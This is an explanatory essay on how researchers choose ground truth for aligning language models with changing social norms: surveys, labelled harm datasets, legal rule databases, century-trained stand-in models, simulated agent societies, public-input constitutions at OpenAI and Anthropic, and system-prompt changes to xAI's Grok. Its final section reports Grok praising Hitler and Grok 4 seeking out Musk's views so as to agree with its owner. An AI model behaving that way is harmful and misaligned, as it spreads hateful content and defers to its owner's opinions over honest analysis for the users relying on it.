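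Survey distributions are a good ground truth for a model's picture of the public, but it isn't obvious how its advice should match them. Suppose a Bangladeshi user asks whether the army should take over. A model that called army rule very good in 13% of conversations and very bad in 39% would reproduce the 2018 survey almost exactly, but it would be useless as an adviser. Telling every user how opinion divides would serve them better, but a test that counts the positions a model takes couldn't score that answer. To use surveys as a standard for advice, someone has to decide how a divided public should translate into one reply.

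### Private opinion and the perceived norm

Most survey questions ask for the respondent's own view, which may differ from the norm the respondent lives under. For example, *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports that 87% of the young married men surveyed in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When each man was asked to guess how many of the others in the room agreed, about three-quarters guessed too low.

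They then told a random half of the men the true figure, and those men were about nine percentage points more likely than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The mistaken belief about other men had been affecting behavior, and a survey of private opinion alone would not have detected it.

A Saudi woman at that time might have asked a chatbot how her husband's friends would react if she took a job. A model matched to private opinion would have answered that most of them approved, while one matched to the perceived norm would have answered that people expected disapproval. The first answer would have been correct about attitudes, but the second may have been a better guide to what her husband feared. A researcher who scored both against the 87% would mark the second as out of date, although it described a belief that men held.

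### Choosing the public and the questions

Even when the answers come from a survey, researchers choose whose answers count. For a chatbot used in Bangladesh, the relevant public could be all adults, adults with internet access, or the chatbot's own users, and these groups may well disagree about army rule. Small exclusions can matter too. Gong and colleagues sorted respondents by race, gender and ideology, and dropped those who did not fit their categories, including the 0.73% who were neither men nor women. Dropping this last group hardly affects a question about taxes, but it removes some of the people most concerned by a question about gender.

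Researchers also have discretion over which questions to use. Durmus and colleagues used 353 questions from one wave of the World Values Survey, while Liu and colleagues used 144 from the same wave and Libovický used 143. Gong and colleagues picked their 84 questions from the Cooperative Election Study by hand. All had sensible reasons for their choices, such as excluding questions about income or personal experience that a model cannot answer. But the resulting tests differ, so a model may do well on one and badly on another.

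Saha and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. For the larger shifts in opinion, models got the direction right in 82% to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. A benchmark with mostly family questions would make the same models seem far better at recognizing change.

Choosing which survey questions to keep can likewise hide that a model has learned its authors' views instead of the public's. Suppose the two sets of views match on 80 of 100 questions, so the model scores 80%. If the authors discard 15 of the other 20 as ambiguous or badly worded, the same model scores 80 out of 85, or 94%. They may sincerely find those questions confusing, since a question can easily look flawed to a researcher who finds its popular answer absurd.

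### Errors that outsiders can measure

Defenders of surveys can accept all of this and still prefer surveys to the alternatives, because much of the error is documented and statisticians can estimate some of it. For a simple random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 respondents and 60% support, that is about 1.5 percentage points. Weighting usually makes it somewhat larger, by an amount that statisticians can also calculate. A comparable estimate of the error in GPT-4o's knowledge of public opinion would require asking the public.

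Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, build on this difference. Their estimate of the public's average answer is

$$\text{estimate}=\bar f_{\text{census}}+\left(\bar Y_{\text{survey}}-\bar f_{\text{survey}}\right)$$

The first term is the average of a model's predictions over a large file, such as census data, that describes people but not their opinions. The bracket is the difference between the survey respondents' average real answer, $\bar Y_{\text{survey}}$, and the model's average prediction for them, which shows how far off the predictions are. Suppose the model predicts 70% support across the census file and 72% among the respondents, but only 60% of the respondents are in favor. The model overestimates their support by 12 points, so subtracting 12 from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

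A biased model does no harm here, because the method uses the survey responses to measure and remove the bias. Over 83 questions on opinions and health, models trained on earlier survey data added only as much precision as 7% to 12% more respondents would have, and language models added less. Wei and Zhu conclude that predictions can supplement a survey but can't replace it. In behavior-correction studies, the same calculation could reveal an LLM judge's average error on a question, even with a modest probability sample.

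Survey respondents are also independent of the researchers whose method is being tested. People surveyed in Bangladesh in 2018 had no stake in whether LANCET or TRACE worked, whereas the LANCET researchers rated their own method's answers and the TRACE researchers wrote the policy that defined success. Researchers who use a survey cannot change its answers when the results count against their method. They can leave out questions, but survey organizations generally publish the full questionnaire, so anyone with access to the model can add them back and score it again.

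This defense is strongest for sampling error and selection by researchers. It is weaker for nonresponse, because researchers can seldom tell from the data what the missing people think. A larger sample also doesn't help if the question asks about the wrong thing. Surveying ten times as many men in Riyadh would have made the 87% more precise, but finding the norm required a second question, about the other men in the room.

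## Can curated benchmarks, old texts or simulated societies stand in for the public?

In many studies of changing norms, researchers take their ground truth from a labelled dataset, a body of written rules, a collection of old texts or a simulated society, rather than from a survey or a judge's guess about public opinion. These sources are cheaper than a new survey and often ready to use. But in each case a fairly small group of people, sometimes the research team itself, decided which answers count as right.

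### Labelled datasets

LANCET used *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset that sorts harmful answers into 14 categories. The guidelines in *Safe RLHF*, a related project, show how annotators assign such labels. They check each question-answer pair against 14 harm categories that the researchers defined in advance, and count it as harmless only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank different answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

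*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the dataset used to test TRACE, extended the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. More than 28 annotators, working with AI, labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs. The researchers also shaped the questions by writing safety guidelines and example prompts for each category, and two language models generated 77.6% of the prompts.

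The choice of categories can change what counts as unsafe. When Ji and colleagues tested existing moderation tools on their labels, OpenAI's tool flagged only 5% of the pairs labelled unsafe, while Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged 87%. Almost all the pairs that OpenAI's tool did flag (96%) were labelled unsafe. The paper describes the tool as filtering five major categories, so its shorter list probably explains part of the gap.

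Some of the 19 categories, such as human trafficking, describe conduct that almost everyone condemns. Others, such as "disrupting public order" and "insulting behavior", probably depend much more on where the annotator lives. *BeaverTails* acknowledges that its crowdworkers tried to judge by "universal values" but had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the preferences in the data.

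A fixed label also records a judgment from one moment. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 labels from 2023, and by 2030 the public has changed its mind on 50 of them. The benchmark would rank a model that still matches every 2023 label, scoring 100%, above a model that perfectly matches the public of 2030, scoring 95%. Developers can still use the other 950 labels to check that a correction hasn't made a model less accurate on norms that stayed the same.

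*BeaverTails*, from July 2023, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from June 2024, are not comparable in the way two waves of a survey are. The categories, prompts and annotation procedure all changed between them, so a difference in the labels would not show that anyone's view of harm had shifted.

### Laws, textbooks and company rules

Written rules are easier to update than labels because a developer can swap an old rule for a new one. In *Align on the Fly*, Xu, Chern and colleagues (2023) built a system around this advantage that needs no training. When a user asks a question, the system searches a database for the rules most similar in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's prompt.

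The database contains 957,778 rules, and 99.6% of them are Chinese laws and regulations. The table shows where the rules came from and how often GPT-4 chose the right answer with and without them.

| Source of the rules | Rules | Test questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laws and regulations | 953,747 | 1,706 on China's judicial exam | 57.2% | 62.3% |
| Chinese laws and regulations | 953,747 | 411 written by GPT-4 | 84.4% | 94.7% |
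| Middle-school morality textbooks | 655 | 741 from the same school subject | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| 57 company and association guidelines | 2,376 | 264 written by GPT-4 | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| NormBank, a dataset of everyday norms | 1,000 | 2,000 from NormBank | 56.1% | 56.6% |

This is an excellent ground truth for law, because a legislature or ministry has the authority to set the answer and the text is public. The moral rules have weaker authority. A textbook author decided what to teach children about helping others, and the financial company S&P Global decided what its staff should do when someone offers them a gift. For NormBank, people labelled behaviors as expected, okay or unexpected, and the rules are GPT-4's explanations of why each behavior fitted its label.

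The tests mostly measure whether a model can find and apply a rule. GPT-4 wrote the automatic questions from the rules, a second GPT-4 checked them against the same rules, and three annotators removed the unreasonable ones. On NormBank, the source closest to ordinary social norms, the rules added only half a point to GPT-4's score. Their effect on other models' NormBank scores varied widely. Llama 2 13B rose from 35.5% to 47.2%, while XuanYuan-70B, the best model on the judicial exam, fell from 53.4% to 49.8%.

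Xu and colleagues present the system as a way to keep up with "ever-changing" values, but none of the five tests compares an old rule with its replacement. Replacing rules would keep a model up to date with the law, but for moral rules it would only keep the model up to date with the textbook, which may change before the public does or years after.

### A chosen point on a map of values

A questionnaire can give the impression that its respondents set the target when they only supplied the measuring scale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 items from the World Values Survey to 106 models. They converted the answers into scores on ten basic human values, including power, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature):

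$$v=\sum_q w_q\odot\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,\phi(a)$$

Here $P(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to item $q$, and $\phi(a)$ converts the answer into scores. For each of the ten values, $w_q$ is +1 if the item counts toward that value, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each value separately.

The researchers placed about 95,000 survey respondents from 2017 to 2022 on the same map as the models. The proprietary models they highlight were on average 0.984 units from the human average, while the typical distance between people was 0.527. In the correction experiments, the researchers tried to move two small models to set targets of 0.85 for power or tradition and 0.15 for stimulation or universalism, rather than toward the human average. A prompt alone raised the power score of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.44 to 0.85.

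Zhang and colleagues use the survey only to decide how far a score has to move, and they choose the target themselves. They count an intervention as effective if it shifts a value by about as much as countries typically differ.

The paper also tests whether the method can predict the least intensive intervention that would work for each value, from a prompt up to further pretraining. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its predictions were right in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20, so always predicting a prompt would have been right 85% of the time.

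Arbitrary targets are reasonable in a test of steering, and the paper openly describes moving models toward "a desired target". The same procedure could track a population if researchers entered, say, Japan's average scores. Even then, it would match ten averages from several years ago and leave out disagreement among Japanese people.

### Nine centuries of text

The World Values Survey covers only a few decades, so it cannot show how values changed over centuries. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used old texts instead. They collected 38 gigabytes of writing from 1221 to 2022 and further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on each century's texts separately. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of nine centuries.

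In the task called PG-Follow, another model receives the preferences of each century's stand-in in turn and has to adjust. To score it, the researchers took 1,868 questions from existing tests of moral choices, moral foundations and worldviews, and expanded them to 5,104 with new wordings and machine-written scenarios. Each model's answers become 19 numbers, one for each dimension of values. The score is

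$$U=\sum_n\cos\big(\phi(\hat s_n),\phi(\theta_n)\big)$$

where $\hat s_n$ is the stand-in for century $n$, $\theta_n$ is the follower after adjusting to it, and $\phi$ converts a model into its 19 numbers. A perfect follower scores 8.

| Method | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the current century, continuing from the last model | 3.579 | 7.034 |
| Learn the current century, starting afresh each time | 4.275 | 6.913 |
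| Learn a first-order forecast, continuing | 0.584 | 6.947 |
| Learn a first-order forecast, starting afresh | 6.238 | 6.784 |
| Learn a second-order forecast, continuing | 2.550 | 6.678 |
| Learn a second-order forecast, starting afresh | 6.753 | 6.624 |

The best score, 7.034, corresponds to an average similarity of 0.88. Some of the low scores probably come from models damaged by repeated training, since a model that can no longer answer sensibly gets zero for that century.

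A similarity of 0.88 is less impressive than it sounds, because cosine similarity can be high even when priorities are reversed. If loyalty and fairness were the only two dimensions, a century's stand-in might score 0.7 on loyalty and 0.5 on fairness. A follower that scored 0.5 and 0.7 would still have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. Summed over eight centuries, that would be about 7.6, more than any method in the table scores. The comparison also needs a model that never adjusted, because only the margin over that model would show how much a method followed the changes.

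Qiu and colleagues' tests of their stand-ins suggest "limited ability of the human proxy models to reflect historical value trends". Models from distant centuries generally differed more in worldview than models from neighboring ones, but all nine were very similar on moral foundations. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. That may be true, but the similarity could also arise because every model began as the same Llama 3, which had already been trained on a huge amount of modern text.

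A sample answer shows that modern layer. When the researchers asked the large 13th-century model how God and the king were related, its answer was that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God". This describes the belief from the outside, as a modern encyclopedia would. Preparing the texts added more modern influence, because another language model, Mistral-7B, cleaned them and translated older English into modern English. The stand-ins also learned to answer questions from about 3,000 modern examples that GPT-4 had judged timeless and free of values.

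The old texts do not represent the people of their time either. Nearly all are in English. The document counts and average lengths that Qiu and colleagues report imply that about 69% of the text comes from Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative documents that also includes letters by American founders. Most people in the 13th century could not write, and later collectors decided which manuscripts to keep. A sample document dated 1269 is about Saint Francis and his companions, and one from 1491 advises readers on how to help a dying friend. The share of religious content in the old texts peaks in the 16th century, during the Reformation. This may reflect what people valued, but it may also reflect what printers published. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and the changing mix of sources.

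The time scale is also an obstacle for behavior correction, because one model covers the whole 21st century up to 2022 and cannot distinguish how people viewed *Gone with the Wind* in 2006 from how they viewed it in 2022. The researchers also removed questions that refer to particular events or recent inventions, to make the test fair to every century. That is sensible for a history of morals, but it excludes most questions about remote work.

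### Societies made of language models

Simulation avoids the problem of missing records because researchers can generate as much behavior as they like. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulates a society of language-model agents, each with a personality, a job, a worldview and a memory. The virtual society runs from 2000 to 2050 and gets a new norm every decade. Every two years an observer, usually GPT-3.5-Turbo, scores how well each agent's behavior and questionnaire answers fit the current norm. The best-adapted agents survive and produce offspring that mix their traits, and the offspring replace the worst-adapted agents.

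The norms are supposed to develop along with the agents. The rule for the next generation's norm is

$$r_{g+1}=\text{Evolve}(h_\lambda,r_v)$$

where $h_\lambda$ is the recorded behavior of the most successful agents and $r_v$ is a direction of change. The researchers wrote both the initial norm and the direction. An example of the direction is a future in which sustainable technology ends poverty and everyone has access to health care and education. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly calls this a controlled approach to how norms emerge.

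In the main experiments, Li and colleagues fixed each decade's norm and questions in advance to make the results reproducible, so the agents could not change what counted as acceptable. A separate experiment let the norms and questions develop during the run.

With the EvolutionaryAgent method, the evolving population's scores stayed fairly stable, while agents using two earlier methods, ReAct and Reflexion, lost points whenever a new norm arrived. Li and colleagues explain that some members of the population probably already suited the next norm. This is useful evidence that selection can help a group of agents keep up with changing norms. As with SynthValueBench, the invented policy test for TRACE, the mechanism is easier to check because researchers know exactly what changed.

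But the changes are not evidence about a real population. Li and colleagues write that nobody can accurately predict how norms will evolve, and that their scenarios are artificial. GPT-4's scores closely matched those of human observers, but this only shows that they agreed on how well agents fitted a norm that someone had supplied. The researchers also do not screen the norms for discrimination or oppression. If they had written a discriminatory norm, the same procedure would have favored discriminatory agents, and the scores could have been just as high.

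### Advice from a radio panel

A study could avoid both invented norms and multiple-choice answers by using free-form advice from real people. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, found such advice in *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio program that has aired since 2003. Listeners send in personal dilemmas, and a panel of usually three guests discusses what the listeners should do. One listener wonders how to react to a partner who keeps seeing an ex-girlfriend and mentions it only when asked.

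The researchers transcribed 347 episodes and obtained 3,023 dilemmas. A language model then listed the actions that the panel advised or discouraged, and did the same for each tested model's answer. A second language model decided which actions matched. Let $A$ be the matched pairs on which the panel and the model take the same side, and $C$ the matched pairs on which they take opposite sides. The two measures are

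$$\text{SAA}=\frac{|A|}{|S_{\text{model}}|+|S_{\text{panel}}|},\qquad \text{EAA}=\frac{|A|}{|A|+|C|}$$

where $S_{\text{model}}$ and $S_{\text{panel}}$ are the two full lists of actions. Suppose the panel lists six actions and the model four. Three match, and the two sides agree on two of those. SAA is then 2/10, or 0.2, and EAA is 2/3, or 0.67.

Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average of the two measures, 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were nearly tied at 0.516 to 0.522. Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored 0.484, so having a local developer did not guarantee a closer match with local advice.

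Two identical lists would get an SAA of 0.5, not 1, if each action matched only its counterpart, and the average would be 0.75. Long answers also lose points, because every extra suggestion that the panel didn't mention lowers SAA, even if most Danes would approve of it. Kostiuk and colleagues note that Mistral Small tended to write shorter answers than the larger Mistral model.

Here the panel decides the right answer, and the producers influence it by choosing the dilemmas. The guests include celebrities and politicians, and the program tries to vary their gender, age, occupation and region. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air, and that entertaining dilemmas may displace ordinary ones. If guests say what they think listeners will accept, their answers are a poor sample of private opinion but perhaps a better guide to perceived norms, which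 most surveys don't measure.

The recordings could also show changes in norms, because each episode has a date and the format has stayed much the same. The published scores pool all the episodes, so older advice counts as much as recent advice. Comparing early and late episodes would test whether a model tracks changes in Danish norms, but with three guests at a time, it would take many episodes to tell a change in norms from a change of guests.

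### Should a model follow public opinion at all?

Qiu and colleagues object to public opinion as a target even when researchers measure it perfectly. Present-day preferences contain moral errors, probably including some that hardly anyone has noticed. Models learn these errors from people and then influence what people believe, which could make the errors harder to correct. The paper calls this danger value lock-in. In a slaveholding society, a model that faithfully followed opinion would have told slaveholders that their conduct was normal.

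This argument is persuasive, but it also points to a problem for surveys. If millions of people take advice from models, later surveys will partly reflect the models' advice. *ProgressGym* simulates this in its PG-Coevolve task, which trains each century's stand-in on the outputs of the model that is supposed to be learning from it.

The proposed remedy is to anticipate moral progress instead of only following the present. In its simplest form, the forecast continues the latest change in a straight line:

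$$\tilde\omega_{n+1}=2\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}$$

Here $\omega_n$ is the preference between two answers in century $n$, coded as −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. If people preferred the first answer in the previous century and prefer the second in the current one, the forecast is +3, a stronger preference for the second. The forecast assumes that the trend will continue, so it will be a bad guess if opinion is about to turn back.

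Qiu and colleagues again score the forecasts by similarity to the stand-ins, but they give later centuries more weight, for a maximum score of 45. With DPO, learning the current century's preferences scored 31.7 and the best forecast scored 31.3. With RLHF, forecasting scored 29.5 and learning current preferences scored 23.3, both below the best DPO result. The researchers call these results exploratory, and the results give little reason so far to prefer forecasting.

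A deeper difficulty is that measuring progress requires a standard for what counts as progress. A score that rewards similarity to later centuries assumes that later values are better, at least on the whole, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. If dates alone defined progress, a model that followed Bangladeshi opinion toward army rule between 1996 and 2018 would have made progress. Anyone who rejects that conclusion is using a moral standard that doesn't come from the dates.

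When researchers study the past, they can at least compare a forecast with what happened next. They can't yet do this for a model corrected in 2026, so someone has to predict future norms or derive them from a moral theory. That person may be right, as the abolitionists were when they were a minority. But the abolitionists argued that slavery was wrong, not that most people already thought so. A research team that wants a model to be ahead of its time can likewise present the view as its own and give reasons for it, instead of calling it a current norm.

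A model could also report accurately what most people think and then advise against it. This would partly address the worry about lock-in, since the model would describe the majority view without endorsing it. But the report would still influence people, because they adjust to what they believe others think. In the Riyadh experiment, an accurate report of what other men thought weakened an old norm. Where most people do support a harmful norm, a similar report might strengthen it.

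## How far do researchers, annotators and developers differ from the public?

The people who set the ground truth are mostly researchers, the annotators they recruit, and companies that write rules for their own models. Substituting their judgments for the public's changes a model's answers only where the two disagree. The clearest comparison is between AI experts' and the public's views on AI. There is less evidence on moral and political questions, and much of it concerns models or written rules instead of the people behind them.

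### What AI experts and the public think about AI

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Many researchers who publish behavior-correction studies, at least those who work in the United States, probably resemble these experts.

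| Share who | Public | AI experts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% | 52 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% | 39 |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% | 29 |
| Expect fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% | 25 |
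| Are highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% | 4 |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% | 2 |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The large gaps between experts and the public are mostly in their predictions of what will happen. Experts may know more about self-driving trucks, so moving a model toward their forecast could make it more accurate. The two groups mostly agree on what ought to happen, which is closer to a norm. Nearly equal shares want more personal control, and about six in ten adults and 56% of experts worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much. Democrats and Republicans differ more on that question (64% against 55%)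 than experts and the public do.

The largest gap between experts and the public remains when people who were unsure are excluded. A third of adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them. Among people who gave a definite answer, 36% of the public and 84% of the experts expected a benefit, a gap of 48 points.

The experts also disagree among themselves. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%, but only 39% of experts at private companies felt the same. A typical university team would therefore be much closer to the public on this question than a typical company team.

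Pew could not weight the expert sample because nobody knows the makeup of the whole field, so the percentages describe only the experts who responded. The percentages also date from 2024, but the public was still wary in June 2025. About half of the 5,023 American adults surveyed that month thought AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

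### Moral and political views

These gaps can't be used to estimate a gap on abortion, race or army rule. Someone who is excited about AI could hold any view on abortion, so a research team could differ from the public much more on one subject than on the other.

The datasets behind LANCET and TRACE give only hints about how annotators differ from the public, such as the similar cultural backgrounds of the *BeaverTails* crowdworkers. To measure how far annotators' labels differ from the public's, researchers would need a sample of the public to label the same responses.

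Researchers have more often measured the models' politics. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in 20 role-played scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven had average scores between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.81, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero could easily be due to chance.

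A model's score doesn't measure its developers' opinions, since a lean can also come from the training text or from annotators. It also doesn't measure the model's distance from the public, because zero on the scale isn't necessarily the public's average. If the average American would score +25, a model at zero would be to the right of the public. If the average were −10, all seven left-leaning models would be well to the left of it.

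Asking people directly can give a different ranking. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on research with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing among major models released by late summer 2025. *PoliticsBench*, however, found Grok the most conservative. The difference might come from testing different versions of Grok or from measuring political leaning in different ways.

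### OpenAI's rules and the preferences of 1,000 people

Developers' written rules are easier to compare with the public's views than their private opinions are. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a test of these rules with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

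Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

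The figure doesn't show that a fifth of the items were contested. OpenAI chose prompts from areas where the right behavior may be subjective, so it probably found more disagreement than a random sample of conversations would contain. However, the ranking model had earlier learned from human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. This may have lowered the figure, since the model's rankings may have matched participants' on points that the written rules leave open.

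The 80% also depends on whether the comparison is with individuals or with the group. If 60% of people prefer the response the Spec favors in every comparison, the Spec agrees with individuals 60% of the time and with the majority 100% of the time. In *CoVal*, a follow-up to the OpenAI study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind. They scored responses using criteria that the participants had written or rated, such as "Give a factual reply only." The higher-scoring response matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the same criteria and participants, the scores matched the participants' averaged ranking in 75% or 76% of comparisons.

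The follow-up also gives some evidence on whether one group of raters can represent another. It included 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries, and the scores correctly predicted both groups' choices slightly more than 60% of the time. So the criteria also helped predict the choices of people who had no part in writing them. But the predictions were only modestly accurate for both groups, and neither group was a probability sample of any population.

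Some disagreement disappeared when the researchers condensed the criteria. In one prompt, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list of criteria for this prompt includes both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, each with a positive rating. The short list, which keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

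### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI adopted some of the participants' preferences and rejected others. According to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. The October 27 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains this rule and includes an example in which a model complies with a request for a persuasive speech supporting an election candidate.

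Participants also gave substantial support to political content tailored to particular people, and to erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI declined to allow the political content because of the risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale, and the October Spec still forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a specific person or demographic group. OpenAI deferred the change on erotica until it had done more research and product work. The Spec still restricts erotica to contexts such as art, news or science, although OpenAI writes that it is exploring how to allow more in age-appropriate settings.

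In these two documented cases, OpenAI kept a rule that it knew differed from what participants wanted. It had reasonable grounds, because participants judged each response in isolation, without weighing access to erotica against children's safety or considering the effect of millions of persuasive letters rather than one. People with time to consider those tradeoffs might have answered differently. OpenAI did not ask participants to approve the final wording, so even the changes it adopted are its interpretation of what they wanted.

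OpenAI presents the Spec as its own policy, so keeping an unpopular rule doesn't substitute the company's judgment for the public's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a guide to intended behavior and a public reference point that people can use to criticize the company's approach. The statement that people "largely agree" with the Spec is different because it describes the participants, and its main support is the 80% figure.

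### Letting the public write the rules

Anthropic had tried a more open procedure in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in which participants could propose rules as well as judge a developer's choices. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the motive was a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how language models behave.

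At the time, Anthropic trained its model Claude with a "constitution", a list of principles that another model used to decide which of two responses was better. Anthropic employees compiled the list, drawing on sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights and on their own experience with language models. Like OpenAI's Spec, it was a developer's standard and was not presented as a description of public opinion.

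Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how about 1,000 Americans wrote an alternative constitution. The organizers sought a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, many people were confused and submitted off-topic statements. But the filter excluded adults who paid little attention to AI, and their views may well differ from the participants'.

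Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on an online platform, which sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions. The organizers removed statements that were, for example, hateful, irrelevant or duplicates, which left 275. From these, they kept the ones that reached a threshold of agreement in both groups, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as principles for training.

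The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly 50% in concepts and values. It put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility for people with disabilities. These differences don't necessarily show that Anthropic's employees and the public disagreed, since a principle can be missing from a list because nobody thought of it. The employees are unlikely to have opposed accessibility, for example.

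Statements that people disagreed about were less likely to reach the public version. The organizers left out a statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups did not agree on them. They also left out a proposal that AI should not be trained with principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, because overall agreement was low. Requiring broad consensus is a fair way to write common rules, but the resulting rules cover little of what divides people, so developers still have to decide how their models should handle those subjects.

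Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution. People found the two equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine social categories of a bias test. On OpinionQA, the test that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew survey questions, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than conservatives, by a small but statistically significant margin.

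The model trained on the public's rules generally matched the public's survey answers less closely than the model trained on Anthropic's rules did. This may be because rules about balance and impartiality don't require a model to answer a survey as most people would.

### How Grok's political answers moved in 2025

Both exercises presented a developer's rules to outsiders. By contrast, xAI changed the political answers of Grok, a deployed model, while describing it as neutral. Grok answers users on X, Musk's social network. xAI can change those answers within hours by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

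The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok with different system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

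Single examples can misrepresent this pattern. Grok told the Times on July 8 that there were potentially infinite genders, and on July 11 that there were only two. That answer moved right on a social issue, but most of the answers that moved left were also on social issues.

The system prompts were probably the cause. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without them, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Some changes also followed complaints by Musk. When asked in May which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok did not choose one. In June, a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. After xAI added an instruction in July to be politically incorrect, Grok answered that the left had been associated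 with more violent incidents. This answer was about the number of incidents, so it did not address the June claim about deaths.

xAI's published explanations cover narrower events. In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. The company attributed this to an update that had brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Soon afterwards, the new Grok 4 was searching for Musk's posts when users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's explanation, which was that the model had inferred that it should agree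 with xAI or Musk. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead.

Grok's case resembles substitution, because the owner's complaints helped steer answers that the company presented as neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". But xAI did not present the new answers as the public's current views. The Times also compared versions of Grok with one another, which doesn't show whether any of them got closer to public opinion. Americans judged Grok to be the most left-wing of the major models that year, so some of its moves to the right may have brought it closer to the average American and some of its moves to the left may have taken it further away, though the reverse may be true on other questions. Comparing each answer with survey respondents' answers to the same question would show which changes brought Grok closer.

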